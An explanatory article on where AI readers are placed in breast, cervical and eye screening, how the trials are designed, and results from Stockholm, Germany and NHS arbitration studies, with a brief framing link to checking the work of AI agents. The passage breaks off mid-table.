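# AI as first reader, second reader or triage filter in screening programmes, and what this implies for overseeing AI agents

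## How screening programmes read images and where AI can be placed

A screening programme invites people with no symptoms of a disease to have regular tests for it, so that doctors can find and treat it early. Breast screening uses mammograms (X-rays of the breast), cervical screening uses cells from the neck of the womb, and diabetic eye screening uses photographs of the retina. In each case, trained people look through a very large number of images, nearly all of them normal, for the few that need following up. Health services have tried using AI systems alongside these human readers, ahead of them and in place of them. Organisations that use AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as editing code or sending messages) face a related problem, because people and other AI systems must check a great deal of mostly acceptable work for a few serious faults.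 Screening researchers have the advantage of trials with tens of thousands of participants and a fairly reliable way to learn, some years later, what the readers missed.

Testing is only one step in the screening pathway set out in WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), which starts with a register of eligible people, continues through invitation, testing, diagnosis and treatment, and ends with the reporting of outcomes. A programme works only if every step does. Breast screening seems to reduce deaths. According to *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, an international meta-analysis found breast cancer mortality roughly 20–30% lower among participants, though researchers still disagree about the size of the effect.

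Few of the people screened have the disease. England's breast programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). England invites women every three years. Programmes that invite them every two years find fewer cancers per visit, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives 5 per 1,000 as typical for Europe. A reader who cleared every mammogram would therefore be right about 99 times in 100. Even very good readers raise more false alarms than they find cancers, and a study must include thousands of women to have enough cancers to compare two ways of reading.

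### From mammogram to biopsy

In most European programmes two readers judge every mammogram, while the United States mostly relies on one. English readers are radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, followed 1,119,191 women through 43 English centres. Each reader alone would have recalled about 5% of women, and the two disagreed on about 3.4%. Most centres sent disagreements to a group for arbitration, while some used a third reader. After arbitration the centres recalled about 4% of women, and roughly one in five of those had cancer.

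Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall. At the two London centres studied in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), the first policy sent 3.9% of women to arbitration and the second sent 11.3%. Arbitration also takes longer than an ordinary reading. Warren and colleagues assumed that it takes five times as much staff time, so a change that reduces reading can save less time overall if it produces more disagreements.

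Centres also differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. Cooper and colleagues estimated that when the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screen, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they could not. It seems that some second readers were copying the first. The evidence is observational, though, and first readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, which copying by second readers cannot explain.

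A recalled woman has further mammograms, ultrasound and, if these look suspicious, a biopsy. This takes far more staff than reading the images, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023), so a method that saves reading time but recalls more women may need more staff overall. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screens. The two readers together recalled 3,540 women, of whom 1,372 had a biopsy and 698 had cancer. The first reader alone would have found 616 of those cancers. The second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false positives, or about six false positives for every extra cancer, compared with under four per cancer for the first reader.

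Cervical and eye screening follow the same broad steps but use different images. In cervical screening, a nurse or doctor brushes cells from the cervix. Many programmes first test the sample for human papillomavirus, the cause of nearly all cervical cancers, and examine the cells only if the virus is present. A cytologist, a specialist in reading cells, then searches a slide that may hold tens of thousands of cells for a few abnormal ones, and a senior colleague reviews suspicious slides. Women with abnormal results have a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, and a biopsy if needed. In diabetic eye screening, a technician photographs the back of each eye, trained graders rate the damage to the retina on a fixed scale, and anyone above a set grade goes to an eye specialist.

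### Counting what readers get right and wrong

Every screened person ends up in one of four groups. True positives (TP) have the disease and the readers flag them; false negatives (FN) have it and the readers clear them. False positives (FP) do not have the disease but the readers flag them, and true negatives (TN) do not have it and the readers clear them. Here are the results from Cooper and colleagues for women whose second reader was blinded, scaled to 10,000 women and three years of follow-up:

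| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 89 (TP) | 307 (FP) | 396 |
| Not recalled | 19 (FN) | 9,585 (TN) | 9,604 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 89 / 108 = 82%
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 9,585 / 9,892 = 97%
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP) = 89 / 396 = 22%

Even with a specificity of 97%, nearly four in five recalled women have no cancer, because cancer is rare among the women screened. If 1,000 of the 10,000 women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 824 true positives and about 280 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to about 75%. For the same reason, in the table, a change to the reading that added one percentage point of sensitivity would catch one more cancer, while one that added a point of specificity would spare 99 women a recall.

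Programmes can report two further measures quickly because neither requires knowing what the readers missed. The recall rate is the share of screened women whom the centre calls back. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women.

An AI reader gives each image a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the image counts as suspicious. Human readers have no explicit threshold of this kind. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so a claim about an AI's sensitivity means little without the threshold used and the specificity at that threshold.

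### Interval cancers and the length of follow-up

Nobody knows on the day of screening which of the cleared women have cancer. Programmes find out later from interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screen is due. The English programme's guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), gives approximate rates of 9 screen-detected and 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, so about a quarter of these cancers are diagnosed between screens.

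Few interval cancers are plain reading mistakes, and some are fast-growing tumours. When reviewers go back to the earlier mammograms, about 80% of these cancers are not visible, 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them as normal, and 7% are cancers that most readers would have caught. The interval cancer rate is therefore a noisy measure of reader error, but it is the only routine measure that does not depend on the readers' own judgement.

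Sensitivity depends heavily on the length of follow-up. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on mammograms from 115,973 British women. Screening had found 876 cancers, 336 more appeared before the next screen, and 789 were found at the next screen three years later. The AI's sensitivity was 91% when only the screen-detected cancers were counted and 54% when all 2,001 were. A reader who flagged exactly the original 876 would have a sensitivity of 44% on the longer count. The shorter count gives an AI no credit for finding a cancer that people overlooked, because it includes only cancers found through human recalls. The longer count lowers every reader's sensitivity by including tumours that may not yet have existed when the mammogram was taken. Measured prevalence also changes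 with the cancers included. Among the studies in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, it was 0.64–0.71% with screen-detected cancers alone and 0.71–1.22% with interval cancers included. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up should not be compared.

Finding more cancer is also not always better. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them (overdiagnosis) leads to needless treatment. The extra cancers that second readers find in England tend to be smaller and of lower grade, which could mean earlier detection or more overdiagnosis. *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) therefore treats sensitivity alone as insufficient and calls for data on interval cancers and the types of cancer an AI finds.

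### Where AI can go

The placements below cover nearly everything that screening programmes have tried. The last column counts human readings before any arbitration.

| Placement | What happens to an image | Human readings |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | One person and the AI judge it separately; disagreements go to arbitration | One |
| Extra reader | People read as usual, and the AI flags cases for another look | The usual number, plus the flagged cases |
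| Triage to one or two readers | The AI score sets how many people read it | One or two |
| Clearing without a human | Images with the lowest scores get a normal result; people read the rest | None, or the usual number |
| First reader that selects | The AI picks out cells or regions, and a person judges the selection | One, of the selection only |
| Decision support | A person reads the image with the AI's marks or score in view, and decides | The usual number |
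| Sole reader | The AI result stands | None |

Small differences in the rules matter within each row. Sossavi and colleagues distinguish second-reader designs that send disagreements to a person from those that recall a woman if either the AI or the human reader flags her. The second kind avoids arbitration but turns every false alarm into a recall. Some clearing designs also recall the highest-scoring women automatically, so people read only the middle band. Placements can also be combined. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI score determined whether one or two people read a mammogram, and the readers of higher-scoring mammograms also saw the AI's marks.

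The rows differ mainly in who could catch an AI error. When the AI is a second reader, a person still reads every mammogram independently and may catch a cancer the AI misses. With decision support, a person also reads every image, but not independently of the AI. A person who sees only the cells an AI has selected cannot notice an abnormal cell it left out. Where the AI clears images alone, its misses come to light only as interval cancers or at the next screen. Using the AI as an extra reader carries the least risk of new misses because every image still goes through the ordinary pathway, but it saves no reading time. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes an example of this from live screening, the GEMINI study in Aberdeen.

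### What each kind of study can show

Most of the early evidence comes from retrospective simulation. Researchers run the AI on stored mammograms with known outcomes and work out what would have happened if its verdict had replaced a human one. This method is cheap, can cover hundreds of thousands of women with years of follow-up, and lets researchers repeat the test when a vendor updates its product. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* reasonably argues that a new randomised trial for every version is impractical.

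Simulation has two weaknesses. The first is differential verification. Women whom the original readers recalled had biopsies, but women whom only the AI would have recalled did not, so some of the AI's apparent false positives may be real cancers. The second is that no reader responded to the AI during the original screening. Several studies therefore had to guess the arbitration result, for instance by using the original second reader's opinion. Warren and colleagues improved on this by having 22 readers arbitrate the cases afresh, but their decisions affected no patient. Readers behave differently in such laboratory conditions, particularly when the test set contains far more cancers than they see in normal practice.

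A paired study applies two reading strategies to the same women during live screening and recalls those whom either strategy selects, as the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm did. The design is efficient because each woman serves as her own comparison, and women flagged by only one strategy are also properly checked. Paired studies provide weak evidence on interval cancers because once doctors have treated a cancer that only one strategy found, nobody can observe when it would have surfaced under the other.

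Randomised trials solve this by assigning women to different pathways and following both groups. They also show how people behave when the AI is actually in use. However, they need to be very large. If there are 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a trial needs nearly 120,000 women in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate. England's EDITH trial is on that scale. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* lists 660,000 women at about 30 centres, randomised by clinic day rather than individually. The trial's cost analysis compares the current two readers with AI as second reader and AI as triage. The trial began in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

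Many of these studies test whether the AI pathway is non-inferior, meaning not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers estimate the difference (new minus old) with a confidence interval, and the new method passes if the lower end of the interval is above minus the margin. The margin deserves as much attention as the verdict. Warren and colleagues allowed a loss of 5 percentage points of sensitivity. Human sensitivity in their study was 48%, because of the long follow-up, so a 5-point loss would have meant missing about a tenth of the cancers that the human readers caught. The lower limit in their results was −0.7 points, well inside the margin, but a lower limit of −4.9 would also have counted as non-inferior.

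Observation of routine use comes last and covers the most people. It can show whether results hold up with ordinary staff and equipment and a changing population. It is poor at showing cause, because the women screened with AI, or the readers using it, may differ from those without it, and a before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed. Even so, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, make monitoring after introduction a condition of any use in screening, including monitoring of recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates. Those rates are available within weeks or months, but counting interval cancers takes two or three years, by which time the programme may be running a different version of the AI.

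## AI as an independent reader: the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm

Until 2021, nearly all the evidence on AI as an independent reader (one whose assessment the human readers don't see before making their own) came from stored mammograms. ScreenTrustCAD was one of the first studies to test it in live screening. Between April 2021 and June 2022, the 11 breast radiologists at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm and an AI system called Insight MMG, made by the Korean company Lunit, read the mammograms of 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Lunit reimbursed some of the hospital's costs but had no role in the design or analysis. Dembrower was one of the 11 radiologists and trained the others to use the system.

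### One screening round, four ways of reading

Every woman went through the same steps:

1. Two radiologists each judged her mammogram normal or abnormal, without seeing each other's opinion or the AI's.
2. The AI scored each image, and the highest score counted for the whole examination. The threshold for "abnormal" was 53.4.
3. If any of the three flagged the mammogram, two radiologists held a consensus discussion, the hospital's form of arbitration, and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's score and its outline of any suspicious area.
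4. Recalled women had further imaging and, if suspicion remained, a biopsy. The researchers counted cancers diagnosed within three months.

Because one flag was enough to reach the consensus discussion, the researchers could work out afterwards what each reading strategy would have produced. For two radiologists, they took the women whom either radiologist had flagged and counted how many of them the hospital recalled and diagnosed. For one radiologist plus AI, they did the same with the women whom the first radiologist or the AI had flagged. They repeated the count for the AI's flags alone and for flags from any of the three readers. A cancer that only the AI flagged therefore counts for every strategy except two radiologists.

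The study's design avoids the differential verification that affects simulations. *AI for mammography screening*, a comment on the study in the same journal, argues that simulated arbitration probably understates what AI adds. The bias can be large. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, a 2025 study of three AI systems on stored Swedish images, the original radiologists did better than the AI systems when the researchers counted only cancers diagnosed within one or two years, but the two were about level with three years of follow-up.

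Dembrower and colleagues used 6,625 stored examinations to fix the threshold in advance, at the level where one radiologist plus AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. They set the non-inferiority margin at a 15% relative loss of cancers, because an earlier study had found a gap of that size between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists. This is generous, since a programme that finds 250 cancers could lose up to 37 of them and stay within the margin, but the results did not depend on the margin.

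### What each combination found

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist + AI | AI alone | Two radiologists + AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to consensus | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Biopsied | 386 | 403 | 349 | 414 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 15 | 17 | 29 | 16 |

One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The net gain was 11 cancers, because the AI flagged 19 that both radiologists had passed as normal, while the second radiologist flagged 8 that the first radiologist and the AI both missed. This is decent evidence that the AI was at least as useful as a second radiologist at this hospital, and weaker evidence that it was better.

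The AI and the first radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists did, so 21% more women went to consensus discussion. The consensus radiologists dismissed most of the additional flags, and recalls fell by 4%. Per 100,000 women, replacing one radiologist with AI would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions. This halves the number of initial readings, but if a discussion takes each of its two radiologists five times as long as a reading, the total work, including discussions, falls by about 31%.

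Two radiologists plus the AI found the most cancers, 8% more than two radiologists alone, but this also led to 5% more recalls and 46% more consensus discussions.

The AI alone found 246 cancers, statistically non-inferior to two radiologists, and led to 47% fewer recalls, since one reader is only one source of false alarms. However, nobody ran this strategy in practice. The consensus radiologists knew whether their colleagues had also flagged the mammogram, and (as the next analysis shows) they relied heavily on that knowledge. A hospital that used the AI alone would send 3,162 women to consensus without an earlier human opinion, and its radiologists might well recall more of them or pick the wrong ones. No person would look at the other 94% of mammograms. Dembrower and colleagues add that an AI should be able to take account of earlier mammograms and current symptoms before it is used this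 way.

The threshold was also hard to set. The researchers aimed for a 2% increase in cancers detected but got a larger one, and they concluded that a programme may need to recalibrate the threshold during use.

### Whose flags the consensus radiologists believed

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the mammograms at the consensus stage by which readers had flagged them. This analysis covers 54,991 women, so its totals are slightly smaller than the main trial's. The last column is calculated from their counts.

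| Who flagged | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (5%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (39%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (83%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |

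The consensus radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single radiologist as one flagged by the AI alone, but recalls after an AI flag were over six times as likely to find cancer. Similarly, women flagged by two radiologists were recalled more often than women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, but flags from a radiologist and the AI led to the detection of nearly seven times as many cancers from almost the same number of flags.

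The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, said the results suggest "a differential reliance on decision support" depending on whether it came from the AI or a colleague. The radiologists may have distrusted the AI and missed cancers as a result. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a 2023 survey of Swedish breast radiologists, gives some reasons for such distrust. Some respondents associated AI with large numbers of false positives and found it tiring to keep dismissing benign findings.

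But a high cancer rate among recalled women does not by itself show that the radiologists recalled too few. If they picked the 86 most convincing cases out of 1,886, those 86 would contain a lot of cancer even if the other 1,800 women had none. Whether they recalled too few depends on how many of those 1,800 had cancer, and nobody checked them at the time. If 1% did, the consensus radiologists dismissed about as many cancers as they found in this group, but if almost none did, they judged the AI's flags very well. The researchers note that the AI may flag mammograms whose signs are less obvious to a radiologist, which would produce low recall without any mistrust. The consensus radiologists had a sensible reason for doubt, since an AI-only flag meant that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong.

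There seems to be stronger evidence that the consensus radiologists gave too much weight to each other. They recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. Eighteen had cancer, so there were about 34 false positives for each cancer, compared with about six for each extra cancer that second readers found in the Dutch study described earlier. The consensus radiologists could see that the AI had not flagged these mammograms, which was useful evidence, but they seem to have made little use of it. Whether they should have used it more is partly a question of values, because clearing all 623 women would have missed the 18 cancers.

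Follow-up can settle the dispute over the dismissed AI flags by counting the cancers that later appeared in those women. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up for this purpose.

### AI as a third reader in Germany

A German study tested the most cautious of these strategies, which adds the AI to the usual two human readers. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, enrolled 15,356 women at six sites of one screening unit between August 2023 and February 2024. Two of ten radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. The AI, Transpara, rated each examination from 1 to 10. Every mammogram rated 10 went to the consensus conference, along with any that either radiologist thought suspicious. There, two readers and a programme director reviewed the AI's findings and decided whom to recall.

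The two radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI added 10, a gain of 9.5% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 16.8%). Consensus cases rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. The two studies thus paid different prices for each extra cancer:

| Cost of each extra cancer from a third reader | ScreenTrustCAD | German study |
|---|---|---|
| Extra consensus discussions | 100 | 86 |
| Extra false-positive recalls | 4 | 14 |

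The burden of extra discussion is similar in the German and Stockholm studies. The German consensus conference recalled a much larger share of the additional cases, 17% compared with 5% in Stockholm, which accounts for most of the difference in false positives. According to Lehnen and colleagues, an earlier programme described by Ng and colleagues avoided the extra conferences by sending mammograms that only the AI had flagged to a single radiologist, and found 7% more cancers than double reading did.

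Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, and all nine were Luminal-A-like, a slow-growing group. Some of these might never have harmed the women, so the gain may include overdiagnosis. But four of the nine were lobular cancers, which tend to be hard to see. Across the study, the AI flagged 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist caught half.

The AI also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues take this as a reason to keep human readers. The worry is reasonable, but the number of cases is very small, and the average radiologist would have missed two of the same 12. Across all 40 faster-growing invasive cancers, the AI found 35 and the average radiologist found 36.

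Lehnen and colleagues also estimated the results of pairing one radiologist with AI, averaged over their ten readers. This pair would have found about 110 cancers from 704 recalls, compared with 105 from 689 for two radiologists. The difference is in the same direction as in Stockholm, which used a different AI product, but it is not statistically significant. They then looked for a better threshold in the same data. Dropping some weak calcification findings and adding dense areas with a score of 9 would have caught five more of the known cancers, but raised the number of AI flags from 1,223 to 1,759. A rule chosen and tested on the same data also usually does worse on new patients.

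### Interval cancers and the lone radiologist

Like other paired studies, neither of these can compare interval cancer rates between strategies. The planned follow-up in Stockholm can show which cancers all three readers missed and which ones the consensus radiologists dismissed. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports a comparison of interval cancer rates from the randomised MASAI trial.

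The other gap is that the paired analysis assumes radiologists would read the same way alongside an AI as alongside a colleague. In ScreenTrustCAD, each radiologist knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram. Once an AI takes the colleague's place, the radiologist is the only person who will look at most women's images. This could make radiologists more careful, or more anxious and quicker to recall women, or more relaxed if they come to trust the AI to catch what they miss.

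The hospital's staff raised these possibilities before the change. Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025), in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, ran sessions with ten employees, including radiologists, radiographers and managers, and interviewed two outside experts. Staff worried about the pressure on a radiologist who alone could catch the AI's mistakes, and about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when one's own judgement would have been better. They also worried that, with only one radiologist reading, a radiographer's note that the woman had reported a symptom might go unnoticed. The hospital responded by having radiographers mark such cases in the image archive so that they go to a separate list.

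The AI replaced one of the two readers at the hospital in June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports a talk by Dembrower comparing 16,217 screens before the change with 26,629 after it. The share of mammograms flagged rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, recalls fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, and reading time fell by 36%. Patients had been waiting five to six weeks, and that wait disappeared.

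The detection figures are less clear. The report gives a rise from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women, but the counts beside those rates (93 cancers before and 154 after) work out at 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000, almost no change. *One AI, one radiologist*, Nicholls's account of a later talk, gives a 12.2% rise in detection and a 26% fall in recalls. It is safer to say that detection did not fall while recalls did.

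The 8.7% flagged in routine use is close to the 8.9% predicted from the paired study for one radiologist plus AI, so the radiologists' habits probably didn't change dramatically. But most of those flags come from the AI, so the total would barely change even if the radiologists had become noticeably less watchful. Comparing flag rates for the radiologists alone before and after June 2023 would be a much better test.

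## AI as second reader with human arbitration: the NHS studies

In Stockholm, the consensus radiologists dismissed 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged, and Dembrower and colleagues could not yet say how many of those came from women with cancer. Two linked NHS studies from March 2026 come closer to an answer, because the researchers used stored mammograms and already knew which women went on to develop cancer. Both tested the same Google system, and Google staff worked on both alongside NHS and university researchers. Kelly and colleagues measured how well the AI reads mammograms on its own. Warren and colleagues then had NHS readers arbitrate between the AI and a human reader.

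### The AI against one human reader

Kelly and colleagues drew 25,000 women from each of five screening services and could use 93% of them. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and "next-round" cancers, which the services found at the following screen.

| | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
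| Women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the next-round cancers. It produced about five extra false positives for each extra cancer, slightly fewer than the second human reader in the Dutch study described earlier.

The AI's advantage was clearest for women attending their first screen. It flagged 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found slightly more cancers. Among women who had attended before, the AI flagged more women than the human readers did. Human readers can compare a returning woman's mammogram with her previous one, while this AI analyses only the current images.

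Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. The number of cancers that at least one reader flagged rose by 18% to 20%, depending on the arbitration policy. One person plus the AI flagged 231 cancers that two people missed, and missed 40 that two people flagged. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in detection, which is misleading because the simulation stops before arbitration. It counts a cancer the AI flagged as found even if arbitrators would have dismissed it.

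### Running the arbitration again

Warren and colleagues analysed 45,602 women from two of the five services, both in London. Each woman appeared in both arms. The human arm used the opinions her first and second readers had recorded at the time, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's opinion with the AI's. Both arms followed each service's own arbitration rule, which sent only disagreements to arbitration at one service and all proposed recalls at the other. This produced 8,732 arbitrations.

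Twenty-two readers from the two centres decided these cases in pairs, on their usual workstations. They first looked at the current mammogram and the previous one, if any. They then saw the earlier readers' notes and, in the AI arm, a copy of the mammogram with boxes around the areas the AI found suspicious. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision and the true outcome.

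The table gives the number of cancers flagged before arbitration and recalled after it, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Total | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 21 (15%) | 8 (6%) | 44 (32%) | 12 (9%) |
| Next-round cancers | 235 | 30 (13%) | 13 (6%) | 80 (34%) | 19 (8%) |
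| All cancers | 723 | 403 (56%) | 347 (48%) | 473 (65%) | 356 (49%) |

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm, a 17% gain, close to that in Kelly and colleagues' simulation. After arbitration the gain was nine cancers, or less than 3%, which could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the original gain came from interval and next-round cancers, and the arbitrators dismissed three-quarters of those the AI arm sent them.

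Arbitration did remove false positives, which is its main job. It raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8%, and that arm recalled slightly fewer women than the human arm (3.9% against 4.2%, not statistically significant). The whole reduction in recalls came from the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, where the rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. At that centre, a woman whom both readers flag is recalled without arbitration. Second readers there could see the first reader's opinion and may sometimes have copied it, which the AI cannot do. This probably explains why fewer false positives bypassed arbitration when the AI was the second reader.

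In the human arm, where no AI was involved, the arbitrating pairs rejected 26 of the 352 cancers that the original service had found, or about 7%. They rejected a similar number in the AI arm. The laboratory setting, in which readers worked through batches of ten cases outside working hours, may explain some of these rejections.

### The 93 cancers that the arbitrators dismissed

In the AI arm, the arbitrators dismissed 117 cancers, 93 of which the AI had flagged. The original service had found 13 of those 93. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were next-round cancers.

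The AI may correctly flag a woman with cancer but mark the wrong place on her mammogram. Expert readers who took no part in the arbitration had marked the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. For interval and next-round cancers, they marked the place on the earlier mammogram where the tumour later appeared.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
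| The cancer and other areas as well | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only other areas | 36 |

So in 36 of the 84 cases, the arbitrators correctly judged that the areas the AI had boxed did not contain cancer. Some of these flags probably fell on women with cancer by chance. The AI marked something on 7% of the mammograms of women who stayed free of cancer, so even if it could not detect early cancers, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers. It flagged about 105, and it marked the right place in a little over half of them. The AI therefore seems to detect some cancers years early, but only about half as many as you would expect from the headline sensitivity.

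Earlier mammograms also seem to have made arbitrators more likely to overrule the AI. Three-quarters of the 93 women had a previous mammogram available, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Readers usually take a suspicious area as benign if it looks the same as it did three years before. The arbitrators also knew that the AI had not seen the earlier images. They said these images changed their decision in 66% of the dismissed cancers that had them, but also in 60% of all arbitrated cases that had them, so this second comparison adds little.

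The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. This is weak evidence about the cause of the dismissals, since people who have just overruled an assessment tend to be dissatisfied with it. The number of misplaced boxes is more informative, because a correct box is easier to dismiss when the boxes next to it are plainly wrong. The dismissed cancers had an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes, against 0.52 for all women with cancer.

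In the survey after the study, 15 of the 21 readers who replied said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve called it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, most of them harmless), and twelve called it unreliable for women with earlier images.

### Were the dismissals mistakes?

Warren and colleagues describe the 93 cases as incorrectly overruled, which is true in hindsight, but the arbitrators had to decide without knowing the outcome. They also overruled the AI correctly for 2,307 women who did not have cancer, so about one in 26 of the 2,400 women they decided not to recall had cancer. Recalling all 2,400 would have meant about 25 false positives for each cancer, compared with about four among the women the arbitrators did recall in the AI arm. Recall also does not guarantee a diagnosis. Some of these tumours may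 have been too small for further imaging to confirm, particularly if the AI had directed the clinic to the wrong part of the breast.

However, an average of one in 26 may hide a group of flags that deserved much more attention. The system scores each box, but the arbitrators saw only the boxes, without the scores or any indication of whether the AI had found a mass or a calcification. They could not tell a box that had barely crossed the threshold from one that had scored near the maximum. If the scores separate cancers from false alarms at all well, arbitrators who saw them could have caught some of the 93 with a modest number of extra recalls. The study did not test this, and there is some reason to doubt it, because the consensus radiologists in Stockholm could see the AI's score and still dismissed nearly all the flags that only the AI had raised.

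Most of the dismissals seem reasonable given what the arbitrators could see. The clearest mistakes are the 13 cancers that the original readers had found at the time. Among the rest, the most likely mistakes are the cases where the AI marked the cancer and nothing else. This pattern is the opposite of automation bias, since the arbitrators were, if anything, too ready to overrule the AI.

Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value and a lesion type for each box, including earlier mammograms in the AI's analysis, reducing the number of false boxes, and telling readers afterwards which flags turned out to be cancer. They also suggest sending cases straight to recall when the AI's confidence is very high. That would stop arbitrators from dismissing these cancers, but it would also remove the check on the AI's most confident mistakes.

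### Half the readings and half as many arbitrations again

| | Human arm | AI arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Arbitrations, centre that arbitrates disagreements | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Arbitrations, centre that arbitrates all recalls | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |
| Arbitrations, both centres | 3,449 | 5,283 | +53% |

The centre that arbitrates only disagreements starts with few arbitrations, so the AI's additional flags increase that number by a much larger proportion. The table also leaves out the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the AI could not process, for example because they had breast implants or more than the standard four images. These women would still need two human readers, which reduces the saving in readings from 50% to 46%.

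Both studies assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Kelly and colleagues took this from an NHS study published in 2005, which timed an arbitration at 132 seconds and a reading by one radiologist at 25. Warren and colleagues report a 40% saving in reading time on this assumption, but their own counts give about 34%, or 31% if the unprocessed women are included. Kelly and colleagues' simulation gives 32%, and the Stockholm figures give about 31%, so around a third is probably the safest estimate.

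In Warren and colleagues' data, an arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading before the extra arbitrations used up all the time saved, so the assumed ratio between the two matters fairly little. A bigger worry is who does the arbitrating. Kelly and colleagues note that some services use radiographers to read mammograms but not to arbitrate, so AI could free radiographers' time while adding to the work of radiologists, who are in shorter supply. Arbitration would also be fairly monotonous, because 93% of the cases that the 22 readers decided did not involve cancer.

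### The silent deployment in London

Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI on live mammograms at 12 screening sites in the same two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. Nobody making decisions about patients saw the results. The AI typically finished reading 18 minutes after the mammogram, compared with two days for the first human reader.

The researchers had set the AI's threshold for each service using that service's older mammograms, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks they found that the AI was flagging far more women than intended, and they reset the threshold using the new data.

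| Women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
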